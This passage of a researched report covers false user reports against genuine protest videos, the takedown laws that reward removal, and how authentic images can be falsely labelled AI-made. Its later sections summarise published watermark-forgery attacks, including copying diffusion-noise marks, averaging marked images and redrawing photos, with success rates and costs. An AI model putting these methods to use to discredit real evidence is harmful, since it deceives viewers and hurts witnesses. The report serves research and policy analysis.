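| | Honest crowd | Hostile crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 800 | 300 |
| False reports | 200 | 700 |
| Removals after correct reports | 380 | 300 |
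| Removals after false reports | 20 | 100 |
| **Total removals** | **400** | **400** |
| **Videos restored on appeal** | **20** | **20** |
| Permitted videos still offline | 0 | 80 |

In the honest crowd, users are mostly right, but the reviewers miss more than half of the real violations. The 200 false reports are sincere mistakes, and all 20 people who wrongly lose a video get it back. In the hostile crowd, the reviewers catch every real violation, but 700 reports come from people who want protest footage removed. Reviewers wrongly accept one in seven of these, and four out of five victims either don't appeal or lose their appeal.

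In both weeks, 600 reports, or 60%, lead to no action. Treating that as the share of false reports would overstate the honest crowd's 20% threefold and understate the hostile crowd's 70%. The appeals don't help, because they leave out people who have given up.

Even a perfect count of false reports wouldn't show why people filed them. If the 700 people in the hostile crowd were instead viewers who found the footage unbearable and sincerely believed it broke the rules, every number in the table would be the same. Platforms can look for signs of coordination, such as near-identical wording, but the published totals don't include that information.

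Counts of punished reporters don't show how common false reporting is. YouTube says it terminates tens of thousands of accounts each year for trying to abuse its copyright tools, which at least shows that the problem is not rare. The EU law requires platforms to suspend people who *frequently* send clearly unfounded notices, and to publish how many they suspended. Two hundred people who each report the bystander's clip once would probably not meet that test. A low number of suspensions can mean that few people lie, that many people each send only a few false reports, or that the platform isn't checking for them.

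### How accurately ordinary people report

Experiments can avoid part of this problem, because the researchers know in advance which posts deserve a report. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2026) describes five experiments in the United States with 1,581 participants. Each person read 48 invented comments below a news story, half abusive and half mildly critical, and flagged any they found offensive and would normally report. The comments were about Democrats or Republicans, or about people on either side of the disputes over vaccination, climate change and abortion.

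Participants flagged between 47% and 60% of the abuse but only 1.3% to 3.5% of the criticism, so they could clearly tell the two apart. They were also more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side. In the abortion experiment with the largest gap, they flagged 65.4% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 53.7% of the same abuse aimed at the other. According to the paper's summary, people were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own group, but those figures come from odds ratios. The actual increase in likelihood is about 7% to 22%.

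For false reports, the mild criticism matters more because it breaks no normal rule. The bias toward flagging criticism of one's own side was small in absolute terms but large in relative terms. In the climate experiment, participants flagged 4.6% of the criticism of their own side and 0.5% of the criticism of the other. In one of the two abortion experiments, people saw attacks on both sides in one feed, and the bias shrank but didn't disappear.

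Even with those low error rates, a large share of flags on a real platform would be false because abuse is rare, just as a good detector can flag mostly genuine clips. If 1% of 10,000 comments were abusive, and readers flagged half of the abuse and 2% of everything else, they would flag 50 abusive comments and 198 permitted ones. About 80% of the flags would be false, although nobody had lied. The real share is probably lower, because the experiment used criticism of a group, whereas most comments are too bland to offend anyone. People on real platforms also report less than paid volunteers who have just been shown how to use the flag button.

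The experiments used only text, but Enock and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans watched a video of a protest. Republicans supported police intervention more than Democrats did when the researchers said the protesters were liberals opposing military recruitment, and the pattern reversed when the researchers said they were conservatives outside an abortion clinic. If viewers split this way over the same footage, some of the people who report the bystander's video will probably believe that it breaks the rules.

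*The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015), a much larger study, reached a more favourable conclusion about users, though it proves less than it seems to. It analysed 10 million reports from 2012 and 2013 on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site that has since closed. Human inspectors checked reported posts before deleting them. The site set no limit on reports and no penalty for false ones, so the reporting system would have been easy to abuse. The researchers nevertheless concluded that users generally didn't abuse it, and that a reported post very likely broke the rules.

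Their evidence was that users who filed many reports also had many upheld by inspectors, with a correlation of 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. These correlations don't show what share of reports was valid. If inspectors had upheld exactly one in ten of every user's reports, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, even though 90% of the reports were false. The high correlations do make it unlikely that a large group of users filed mostly false reports while others filed mostly true ones.

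The same study gives stronger evidence for caution about banning users based on how many flags they receive. About 32% of active users received at least one flag, but Yahoo suspended only 16% of them. About 40% of suspended users had never received a flag. People who posted more also collected more valid flags, so a simple threshold would catch busy contributors, such as an account that posts hundreds of clips from a protest, along with abusers.

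### Evidence that nobody counts

No public dataset shows how many of the removed items were evidence of abuses. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million entries to the EU database in six months, but each entry describes only the decision and cannot be traced to a particular post. A researcher may learn that a platform removed a video on a certain day for violence, but not whether it showed a police beating or a scene from a horror film.

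Better figures on mistakes would only partly help. Meta now publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that it considers correct, alongside its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But if a moderator correctly applied a rule against graphic violence and deleted the only recording of a killing, the removal would count as correct in Meta's figures.

The published numbers also don't show how much of the damage starts with a report. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 96% in the second half of 2025, meaning that 4% of what its systems flagged was permitted. If the same rate held for the 172 million actions that Facebook took on its own initiative, almost 7 million were mistakes. Facebook took 155,213 actions after Article 16 notices, so even if all of those were wrong, they would be a small fraction of that number. The comparison is crude, because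 more than three quarters of Meta's database entries concern accounts rather than posts, and because ordinary reports under Facebook's own rules don't count as Article 16 notices. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a false report is to blame whenever a genuine video disappears.

Outsiders could count some of the losses by saving copies of clips from a protest and checking later which ones had disappeared. They would know what each clip showed, which the EU database doesn't record. But uploaders delete some videos themselves, sometimes out of fear, and the platform would still have to disclose whether anyone had reported the other missing clips.

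## Takedown deadlines and penalties for false notices

A platform that receives a notice against the bystander's video can leave the video up, delete it, or pay someone to check whether the notice is true. Lawmakers can make platforms liable for illegal material that stays online, set a deadline for removal, and protect platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Each measure helps people with honest complaints, but together they can make deleting a genuine video cheaper than reviewing it.

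### The price of checking

Let *q* be the probability that a notice is valid, *L* the penalty a platform expects for leaving up material it should have removed, and *W* its loss from removing a permitted post, mainly an annoyed user and perhaps an appeal. Checking a notice costs *C*. Let *e* be the share of valid notices that reviewers, even careful ones, reject or reach too late. Assume, generously, that reviewers never remove a permitted post by mistake.

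| Choice | Expected cost | If every failure brings a fine | If one failure in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up without checking | *qL* | $5,309 | $53 |
| Remove without checking | (1 − *q*)*W* | $18 | $18 |
| Check, then decide | *C* + *qeL* | $58 | $6 |

The fine is $53,088, the maximum for one violation of the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which covers intimate images published without consent. The other figures are invented: one notice in ten is valid, a wrong removal costs $20, a check costs $5, and 1% of valid notices are mishandled.

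If the platform is fined for every valid notice it misjudges or handles late, it does best to remove everything reported, even though nine in ten notices are false. Most of the cost of checking comes from these fines on the few valid notices, not from the reviewer's $5, so a short deadline discourages checking even where wages are low.

In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* (2026), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says that a lawyer asked whether a post is worth $53,000 will always advise taking it down. That is true if the fine is certain. If fines are rare, checking becomes the cheapest choice in the example, but only because a wrong removal costs the platform $20. If a wrong removal costs $2, removing posts unchecked costs $1.80 and is the cheapest choice in both columns. A platform that loses almost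 nothing by deleting a genuine video has little reason to check, however small the fine.

### Copyright notices in the United States

Section 512 of the Copyright Act, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, protects a platform from damages for its users' infringements if it removes material "expeditiously" after a proper notice. The section sets no deadline in hours. The sender must sign the notice, identify the work and the copy, give contact details and declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. Only the claim to act for the rights holder is made under penalty of perjury. The penalty therefore covers an impostor who claims a bystander's clip, at least on paper, but not a record company that wrongly objects to a song playing in the background.

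The uploader can answer with a counter-notice, which must include a name, address and telephone number, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and consent to be sued in a US federal court. The platform sends a copy to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court. A platform that skips these steps loses its protection against a lawsuit from the uploader. A false notice can keep a video offline for two weeks even if the uploader replies the same day.

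The complainant may not need a counter-notice to learn who filmed a video, because Section 512 also lets a copyright owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the platform identify an alleged infringer. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena, and no judge looks at the merits first. The applicant has to swear that the purpose is to protect a copyright. The platform or uploader can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but an anonymous witness would have to find out in time and pay a lawyer.

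Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing owes the uploader damages and legal fees if the platform removed something because of the false claim. Loren (2014) reviews three court cases on this rule. The most relevant to suppressed evidence involved Diebold, which sent notices against people who had published its internal emails about flaws in its voting machines. A federal court found in 2004 that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and the company paid $125,000. The same year, in a case against the Motion Picture Association of America, an appeals court ruled that a sender needs only an honest belief that the material infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable. In 2015, the same court ruled on a notice against a mother's video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. It held that senders must consider whether a use is lawful before they complain,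 but again accepted an honest belief as enough. The rule therefore works best against a known company that left a paper trail, and offers little help to the Ghanaian news site that went offline because of two fake email accounts.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms in the US that mainly host users' material to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that they did not consent, and contact details. The sender does not have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, and the removal rules contain no penalty for a false request and no counter-notice process.

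A reviewer who opens the bystander's clip can see that it isn't intimate. A false request is more likely to succeed against a video of guards strip-searching a prisoner, because the video may count as intimate and the reviewer can't tell from the footage whether the request came from the prisoner or from a guard using his name. The Act's criminal provisions exempt images of adults that are a matter of public concern, but the removal rules lack this exception, according to a coalition letter quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*. If the prisoner himself requests removal, the request isn't false, and the platform must remove the video even though it is evidence.

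It is unclear how much checking the Act allows. The law firm ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) describes two readings of "valid". Under the first, a complete form is enough, even if an impostor sent it. Under the second, the image must really be intimate and published without consent, and the platform has 48 hours to judge whether it is. The Act protects good-faith removals only where the unlawful publication is "apparent", which seems to call for some judgement. Still, American platforms' terms of service let them remove almost anything, so an uploader would struggle to win a lawsuit with or without that protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that platforms might contest fines under Section 230, the US law that shields them from many claims over users' posts. That would lower the expected penalty in the comparison above.

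The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rules, announced in May that it was already monitoring platforms, and it opened a site for complaints about them (FTC, 2026). Its guide for businesses recommends giving each request a tracking number and explaining any refusal to the sender, but has no similar advice about telling the uploader. The guide also encourages platforms to share digital fingerprints of removed images, so one successful false request could block a video on several platforms.

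The FTC wrote to companies including Meta, TikTok and X before the deadline, and later warned 12 companies that offer tools for making nude fakes. In September it was still asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline. The prison sentences come from the law's criminal provisions. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler was sentenced to 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. A count involving an adult carries at most two years, so one such count cannot account for his sentence.

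Warnings about abuse of the removal rules remain predictions. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) notes that only the platforms know how many false requests they receive and that the Act doesn't require them to publish anything. It asks them to report how many requests they rejected and how many images they put back.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist to X, then reported them while posing as those people. X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law within 25 hours, but none of the 25 reported under its own nudity policy within three weeks. Victims can cite this as proof that voluntary policies fail, but it also means that 25 copyright complaints from invented people succeeded. X may have had few doubts about deleting nude images, though,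 and might examine a complaint about a protest video more closely.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets no deadline in hours for ordinary notices. A platform is not liable for illegal posts if it doesn't know about them, or if it removes them expeditiously once it does. A notice establishes knowledge only if a diligent reviewer could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, so a bare assertion that a protest video is illegal shouldn't pressure a platform into deleting it. Senders must explain their reasons, give their name and email address, and confirm that they believe the notice is accurate. They can stay anonymous when they report child sexual abuse, which protects witnesses who are afraid to be identified but also people who make this especially damaging accusation falsely.

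The EU's Digital Services Act gives uploaders more protection against wrong removals than American law does. The platform must tell the uploader which law or rule it applied, which facts it relied on and, where relevant, whether it acted on a notice. This also applies when it removes a post under its own rules, such as a ban on graphic violence. The uploader has at least six months to appeal free of charge, and the platform may not leave that decision to software alone. An independent dispute body can then review the case, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. National regulators don't decide on individual posts. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells users that it can examine whether a platform met its obligations but won't act as a moderator.

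Regulators award trusted flagger status to organisations that are independent of the platforms. Flaggers must publish a yearly report that counts their notices by platform, type of content and outcome, according to legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*. The online commentary *Article 22* explains that if a flagger's notices get worse, the platform can alert the regulator, which can withdraw the status. Yearly totals would hardly reveal a flagger that is careless only in its notices about one protest movement and careful in those about scams.

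Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* quotes a rule that requires platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Platforms must do the same to people who keep filing baseless appeals. The rule doesn't provide compensation for the uploader.

| | US copyright law | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Digital Services Act |
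|---|---|---|---|
| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | No fixed time |
| Sender's declaration | Good faith, with authority to act under penalty of perjury | Good faith | Good faith |
| Uploader's way back | Counter-notice | None required | Appeal, then dispute body |
| Cost of a false notice | Damages for a knowing lie | None in the removal rules | Suspension of frequent senders |

These rights depend on how well the platforms' appeal forms work. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram don't let users explain themselves or attach evidence, so a bystander could not send Meta the original file from her phone. The law also protects only users in the EU, so it doesn't cover the Albanian and Serbian accounts that Instagram suspended.

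### Shorter deadlines elsewhere

India has cut its deadlines much further. Since February 2026, its IT Rules have given platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove material after a court or government order. Platforms have two hours, down from 24, when a person complains that an image shows them nude or impersonates them electronically, including a morphed picture. The two-hour limit matters more for false reports because any private person can trigger it by complaining. If an officer complained that a video of a beating was a morphed image of him, the platform would have two hours to decide whether the video was genuine.

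That same month, the UK government announced that it would require platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. Australia gives platforms 24 hours after its online safety regulator issues a removal notice, so an official considers the complaint before the platform has to act.

### Victims, civil liberties groups and safeguards

Victims of intimate-image abuse have strong reasons to want fast takedowns. NNEDV, a US network against domestic violence, writes in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* that abusive partners use such images to coerce, extort and retaliate. Techdirt, though critical of the Act, acknowledges victims' fear that anyone who looks them up will find the pictures. Williams (2025), in *A "Victory for Survivors" or "Bittersweet News"*, quotes Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who discovered deepfakes of herself and decided that young women with no recourse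 could not wait for a better bill.

The critics include victims' advocates such as Mary Anne Franks of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative. She wrote the model law behind much of the criminal part, but she called the removal provision a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than it helped. Other groups worry about the law's effect on journalism that contains nudity, and about who enforces the law, since Donald Trump said publicly, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would rather enforce existing laws than create a new takedown system. It points out that even copyright law, which it considers widely abused, has a provision against abuse.

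The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted down an amendment to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, proposed by Democrat Frank Pallone, that was meant to limit false reports. A penalty for knowingly false reports wouldn't delay any removal, but an abusive former partner could use it to threaten a victim with a lawsuit over a true request. Copying copyright law's counter-notice, which lets uploaders contest a removal, would be worse, because an abuser could lie in it and get the image back online after two weeks. NCOSE's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!* argues that copyright takedowns prove the notice-and-takedown model works. But copyright law contains both safeguards, so supporters who make this argument can hardly object in principle to giving uploaders some way to respond.

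Taking the image down while a human reviewer considers an appeal would probably suit both sides best. Victims would keep the 48-hour takedown deadline, and the uploader of the strip-search video could show who had really sent the request. However, the video would stay offline until the review ended.

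## How an authentic picture acquires an AI label

Attackers can also leave genuine evidence online and make it look synthetic. Someone who wants a false AI label on a bystander's video usually can't alter the file on her phone or the post on her account, but he can download the video, change his copy and get people to check that copy instead. He might make a small AI edit, forge a watermark, or have a generator redraw the picture. Checkers also mislabel genuine pictures when no attacker is involved.

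Researchers have forged many published watermarks in the laboratory. The best-documented cases of authentic pictures getting AI labels in everyday use are mistakes. A developer claims to have cracked SynthID, the most widely used watermark of this kind, but Google rejects the claim.

### A true mark on a trivial edit

Young and colleagues describe the simplest method in their first attack scenario. The attacker opens a genuine photograph in a generative AI tool and uses its "fill" or "erase" function to change something unimportant, such as a patch of pavement behind the officers. The tool embeds a watermark and attaches a manifest that accurately records that AI was used on part of the picture.

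What viewers learn next depends on the checker. A good one reads the manifest, shows a thumbnail of the original and outlines the edited area, so viewers can see that AI changed the pavement and not the officers. A crude one reads only the watermark and reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified.

Stronger cryptography would not stop this attack, because every mark on the file is accurate. The mistake happens when a checker shortens "AI changed a small part of this" to "AI". Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, announced that anyone could use Google's chatbot to find out whether Google AI had generated or edited an image. The correct answer is "yes" both for a real photograph from which Google AI erased a litter bin and for a picture of a beating that Google AI generated entirely.

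Ordinary sharing makes the crude reading more likely because it often removes the manifest but not the watermark. After a few reposts, the watermark may be the only evidence left, and it shows only that an AI tool was used on the file.

The bystander could trigger the AI label herself by using an AI eraser to hide a child's face before posting. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps also apply AI touch-ups without the user's knowledge. MSPowerUser's *Google Photos' SynthID AI labels on AI content* reports that Google Photos adds SynthID to pictures edited with its generative Magic Editor, but that very small edits may go unmarked. An attacker therefore needs an edit large enough to trigger the mark but too minor to change what the picture shows.

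Lawmakers also have to distinguish minor edits from substantial ones. According to Young and colleagues, a California law will require large platforms from January 2027 to tell users when reliable provenance data shows that AI generated or "substantially altered" content. Retouching a patch of pavement shouldn't count, but a watermark alone can't show whether an edit was substantial. Young and colleagues say it is hard to separate touch-ups from edits that change the meaning, even with a full editing history.

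### The smallest change that fools a decoder

Watermark forgery doesn't require the company's own tool to edit the picture. The forger takes a genuine picture *x* and looks for the smallest change *δ* that makes the decoder report a valid mark:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_k(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \tau$$

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the score that the decoder computes with its secret key *k*, and *τ* is the score at which it reports a mark. Many watermarks carry a hidden message of bits. For these, the score is the share of bits that the decoder reads correctly, and an unmarked picture matches about half of them by chance.

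Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *WMCopier*, give the example of a 40-bit message and a threshold of 26 correct bits. About 4% of unmarked pictures would reach that threshold by chance, and a forger who starts from around 20 correct bits needs only about six more. Raising the threshold to 35 bits would let through fewer than one unmarked picture in a million and make forgery harder.

A forger doesn't know the key and often can't run the decoder, so he can't solve this problem directly. He needs a substitute for the decoder's score, which he can get from a picture that already carries the mark.

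### Why forgers can copy a mark they can't read

Most decoders check whether a mark is present but not whether it belongs to that picture. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters for watermarks that software adds to a finished picture.

If a watermark adds nearly the same faint pattern to every picture, averaging many marked pictures cancels out their contents and leaves the pattern. Averaging 100 marked images reproduced every bit of the CIN watermark and 91% of the bits of MBRS, but only 59% for Video Seal, whose pattern changes with the picture. Random guessing would get about 50% of the bits right.

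The researchers' own method needs one marked image. They trained a model to score clean photographs above ones with artificial ripples, lines and noise. They then used the model to clean up the marked image, and added the difference between the two versions, an estimate of the mark, to a new picture. This recovered 83% of Video Seal's bits. Video Seal's pattern changes with the picture, but its decoding depends little on the picture. The method recovered the fewest bits, 61%, from TrustMark, whose embedding and decoding both seem to depend heavily on the picture.

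Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Some watermarks, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, put a pattern in that starting noise. To check a picture, the company runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reject and Report* that running the image-generation process backwards requires no secret. A forger with a public image model can estimate the noise behind one marked picture, then alter a genuine photograph until the same method gives similar noise. The forger doesn't need to understand the pattern to copy it.

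Wang and colleagues tested two watermarks that, under cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect without the key. They copied the watermarks onto ordinary photographs and set the decoders to flag at most one unmarked picture in a million. The decoders still detected the watermark in 98% to 100% of the forgeries. The researchers list discrediting authentic photographs among the harms of such forgery, and propose a watermark that would expose the copying.

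A watermark's robustness can also make it easier to forge. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness, which keeps a mark readable after compression or cropping, from security, which stops outsiders from adding one. *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that many different pictures lead back to the same starting noise. Its attack, tested on four watermarks, slightly alters a genuine picture so that it falls into that group. A decoder that tolerates heavy compression has to accept a larger group, so the forger probably has to change the picture less.

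### What forgeries cost in picture quality

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced the noise-copying attack in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* and illustrated it by moving the watermark from an AI-generated picture of a diving cat onto a picture of the moon landing. They used one public model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to forge watermarks from four other generators. After 150 rounds of adjustment, the decoders detected the Gaussian Shading watermark in 95% to 100% of the forgeries. Detection of the Tree-Ring watermark ranged from 23% on FLUX.1, whose design is quite different from the public model's, to 100% on a variant of the public model.

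These forgeries were visibly worse than the originals. Researchers often measure the difference with PSNR, a score in decibels that rises as two pictures become more alike. Müller and colleagues got roughly 20 decibels, which means a typical pixel was off by about 10% of the range from black to white. Faces and text suffered especially, so they added an option to keep the original pixels in chosen areas. A forger working on the bystander's footage would probably use it for the officers' faces and badge numbers, because smeared details there would make people suspicious.

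Gaussian Shading can also identify the user who generated a picture. In the main tests, which had 100,000 possible users, the decoder attributed forgeries to the user whose mark had been copied as often as it detected a mark in them. If the bystander had posted an AI picture made with such a system, a forger could copy its mark onto a frame of her video and make it look as if she had generated the image of the beating.

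Dong and colleagues got much cleaner results, but needed 5,000 marked images. They trained a diffusion model on these until it reproduced the mark in every image it generated. Then they added a little noise to a real photograph and used the model to remove the noise, which added the mark. On three collections of real photographs, decoders detected the HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature marks in at least 99.9% of the forgeries, and the DWT-DCT mark in 89% to 95%.

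Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) described a faster forgery method in *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models*. Like Müller and colleagues, they estimated the noise behind a watermarked picture, but they then used public image-restoration models to redraw the genuine photograph from that noise. This took 4 to 29 seconds per picture, compared with almost 20 minutes for the earlier attack. The forged pictures also looked better, though the decoders often detected the watermark less reliably.

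| Attack | Marked images needed | Watermarks | Result | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1 | Gaussian Shading | 95–100% detected | 10% |
| Müller and colleagues | 1 | Tree-Ring | 23–100% detected | 10% |
| Souček and colleagues | 1 | CIN, MBRS, Video Seal, TrustMark | 100%, 83%, 83%, 61% of bits correct | 3% |
| Dong and colleagues | 5,000 | DWT-DCT, HiDDeN, RivaGAN, Stable Signature | 97% detected on average | 2% |
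| Zhu and colleagues | 1 | Gaussian Shading | 61–100% detected | Whole picture redrawn |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable because the decoders had different thresholds. Dong and colleagues used a loose threshold that would flag one unmarked picture in twenty. But their forgeries matched 95% of the message bits on average, which would be 38 bits of a 40-bit message. An unmarked picture would match that many bits less than once in a billion tries, so a much stricter threshold would probably still have accepted most of the forgeries.

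Souček and colleagues report the share of correct bits instead of detections. For MBRS, which carries 256 bits, their figure of 83% means about 212 correct. That is far above chance, since an unmarked picture gets about 128 and has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 166.

*PP-Mark* (2026) later supported the finding of Müller and colleagues. It repeated their attack on 100 pairs of marked and genuine images, fooling Tree-Ring in 92% to 97% of cases and Gaussian Shading in all of them. But this was the easiest case for a forger, because the same model served as both the company's generator and the forger's stand-in for it.

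Forgers also face limits. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that a forger without inside access to the company's generator can't reduce the distortion below a certain level. Souček and colleagues point out that methods like the one in *WMCopier* need thousands of images with the same hidden message, while newer watermarks can vary the message by user or date.

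These experiments also used still images. The bystander's forty-second video has about 1,200 frames at 30 frames per second. Redrawing all of them would take between one and ten hours at the speeds Zhu and colleagues measured, compared with more than 16 days for the earlier attack. The redrawn frames might not match one another, but one forged frame and a screenshot of the positive check could be enough to start a rumour.

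### The dispute over SynthID

The attacks described above targeted watermarks that researchers could study openly. Dong and colleagues say that their attack also worked on Amazon's closed system, and they reported it to the company. Forging Google's SynthID would matter more, because many people now rely on it. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, so a false mark can now suggest that a picture came from either Google's or OpenAI's generators.

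People are also learning to trust a positive result. In July 2026 a SynthID check exposed a hoax photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell, whose health was the subject of rumours. *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, published by The Next Web, reports that the watermark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms. The result was correct and useful, but a forger could exploit the trust such successes create.

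In April 2026 a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID watermark, and said he could strip it from pictures and insert it into others. Google denied this. Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, answers "Kind of, but not really." According to AI Directory, the developer had no special access; he generated about 200 test images with Gemini and averaged them to bring out the watermark's pattern.

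Inserting a watermark threatens genuine evidence, although removal got most of the attention. Google told The Verge that it is "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", which doesn't address insertion. AIChief's *Google's AI Watermark System Cracked?* reports that the developer conceded he had confused the decoder rather than deleted the mark. This weakens his claim about removal but leaves open whether the tool can insert a watermark.

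In experiments by Souček and colleagues, averaging worked against CIN and MBRS, which add much the same pattern to every picture, and failed against Video Seal, which doesn't. If SynthID's pattern also depends strongly on the picture, 200 averaged images probably aren't enough to forge it. The developer could settle the question by inserting his mark into genuine photographs and letting someone else run them through Google's checker.

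Public checkers also let a forger test his work, an advantage that most of the laboratory attacks did without. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which an attacker repeatedly queries a decoder and uses its answers to improve his forgery. They recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its decoder to the public. Google and OpenAI have both opened checkers, which help honest users but also let a forger discard failed attempts and publish only one that passes.

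Google's technical paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) acknowledges that watermarking alone "does not solve the provenance problem" and has to work with other tools, including content credentials.

### A synthetic copy cited against the original

An attacker can avoid forging an AI mark by asking an image generator to redraw a bystander's genuine photograph as closely as it can. The generator marks the copy as AI-generated, so a check of the copy correctly comes back positive. The attacker then publishes that result as if it applied to the original.

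Reading the manifest helps less with an AI-generated copy of an authentic picture than with a trivial edit, because AI did produce the whole copy. A checker that displays the source image would help, but only if the generator recorded that image and the manifest survived. Otherwise, people have to ask which file someone checked.

The nearest real case involved an altered photograph of an arrest. In January 2026 the White House posted an image on X that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The Intercept (2026) reports that less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a photograph of the same scene, in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Gemini's first response to the reporters was that the White House version carried Google's watermark.

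The Intercept correctly used that result as evidence against the altered version. Someone trying to discredit the arrest photograph could have quoted the same result without saying which version it came from. Nobody appears to have done so, and it would have been difficult because a government official had already posted the genuine picture. A bystander with forty followers would be easier to discredit, especially if the synthetic copy spread further than her video.

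Software could make the same swap by accident. Platforms find copies using digital fingerprints, which can be "soft", meaning that they stay similar when somebody crops or compresses a picture. A close synthetic copy could have nearly the same fingerprint as the original, so a platform that extended the copy's AI label to every match could also label the bystander's post. Young and colleagues recommend that people review such matches, partly because unrelated pictures can also share a fingerprint.

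The bystander's post probably came first, and her video contains the moments before and after the frame that the attacker redrew. Both facts help her if somebody compares the versions, but a viewer who sees only the copy and a positive check has no reason to look for another version.

### Mistakes without an attacker

In spring 2024, Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI", often because their metadata contained standard signals of AI use. Photographers, including former White House photographer Pete Souza, soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching.

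Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that AI had only edited, and kept it visible on those it judged to be fully generated. The new wording was less accusatory, but the photographers had also objected that the label turned a signal that software had used some AI feature into a public statement about the whole picture. Their cases involved no attacker, but someone using the method that Young and colleagues describe would rely on the same simplification.

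The German photographer Georg Berg had a different problem, because he says he used no generative AI. He photographed four elderly men in traditional Swiss dress with a Canon camera and saved the picture as a RAW file, the camera's largely unprocessed data. In Adobe Lightroom, he adjusted the exposure and used masks to edit the men separately from the background. When he uploaded the result to Gemini, Gemini's answer was that Google AI had edited or generated "most or all" of the image. The picture carried valid content credentials from Adobe that documented his manual edits.

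Berg sent the case to Google's reward programme for reports of AI flaws on 11 February (*Novel Vulnerability Report*, 2026). He proposed that Google compare a positive SynthID result with a picture's signed editing history before calling it AI. Heise's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) reports that Google replied "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" after about 60 seconds. Heise takes this to mean that Google mislabels authentic work on purpose, but also suspects that the rejection was automated. If it was, the phrase is little evidence of what anyone at Google thought.

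Berg calls the fault "systemic", but his report documents one photograph. He attributes the label to careful masking, which he says produced patterns that SynthID misidentified as AI. He developed this explanation in conversation with Gemini, which isn't good evidence of why the decoder gave its result. The explanation is also doubtful because SynthID's decoder looks for a signal that Google planted, whereas looking for unnatural precision is closer to how an AI detector works. The result could have been a chance false positive, or the error could have been in the chatbot rather than the decoder. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found in July that Gemini could repeat one file's SynthID result for other files in the same chat, a fault that Google later said it had fixed.

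Repeating the check on the same file in separate chats, with the original RAW file for comparison, would help distinguish between these explanations. Berg offered Google the RAW file and the record of his edits. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* now lists both SynthID and content credentials among the things Gemini checks, which is part of what he asked for. A checker that reads both still needs a rule for when they disagree.

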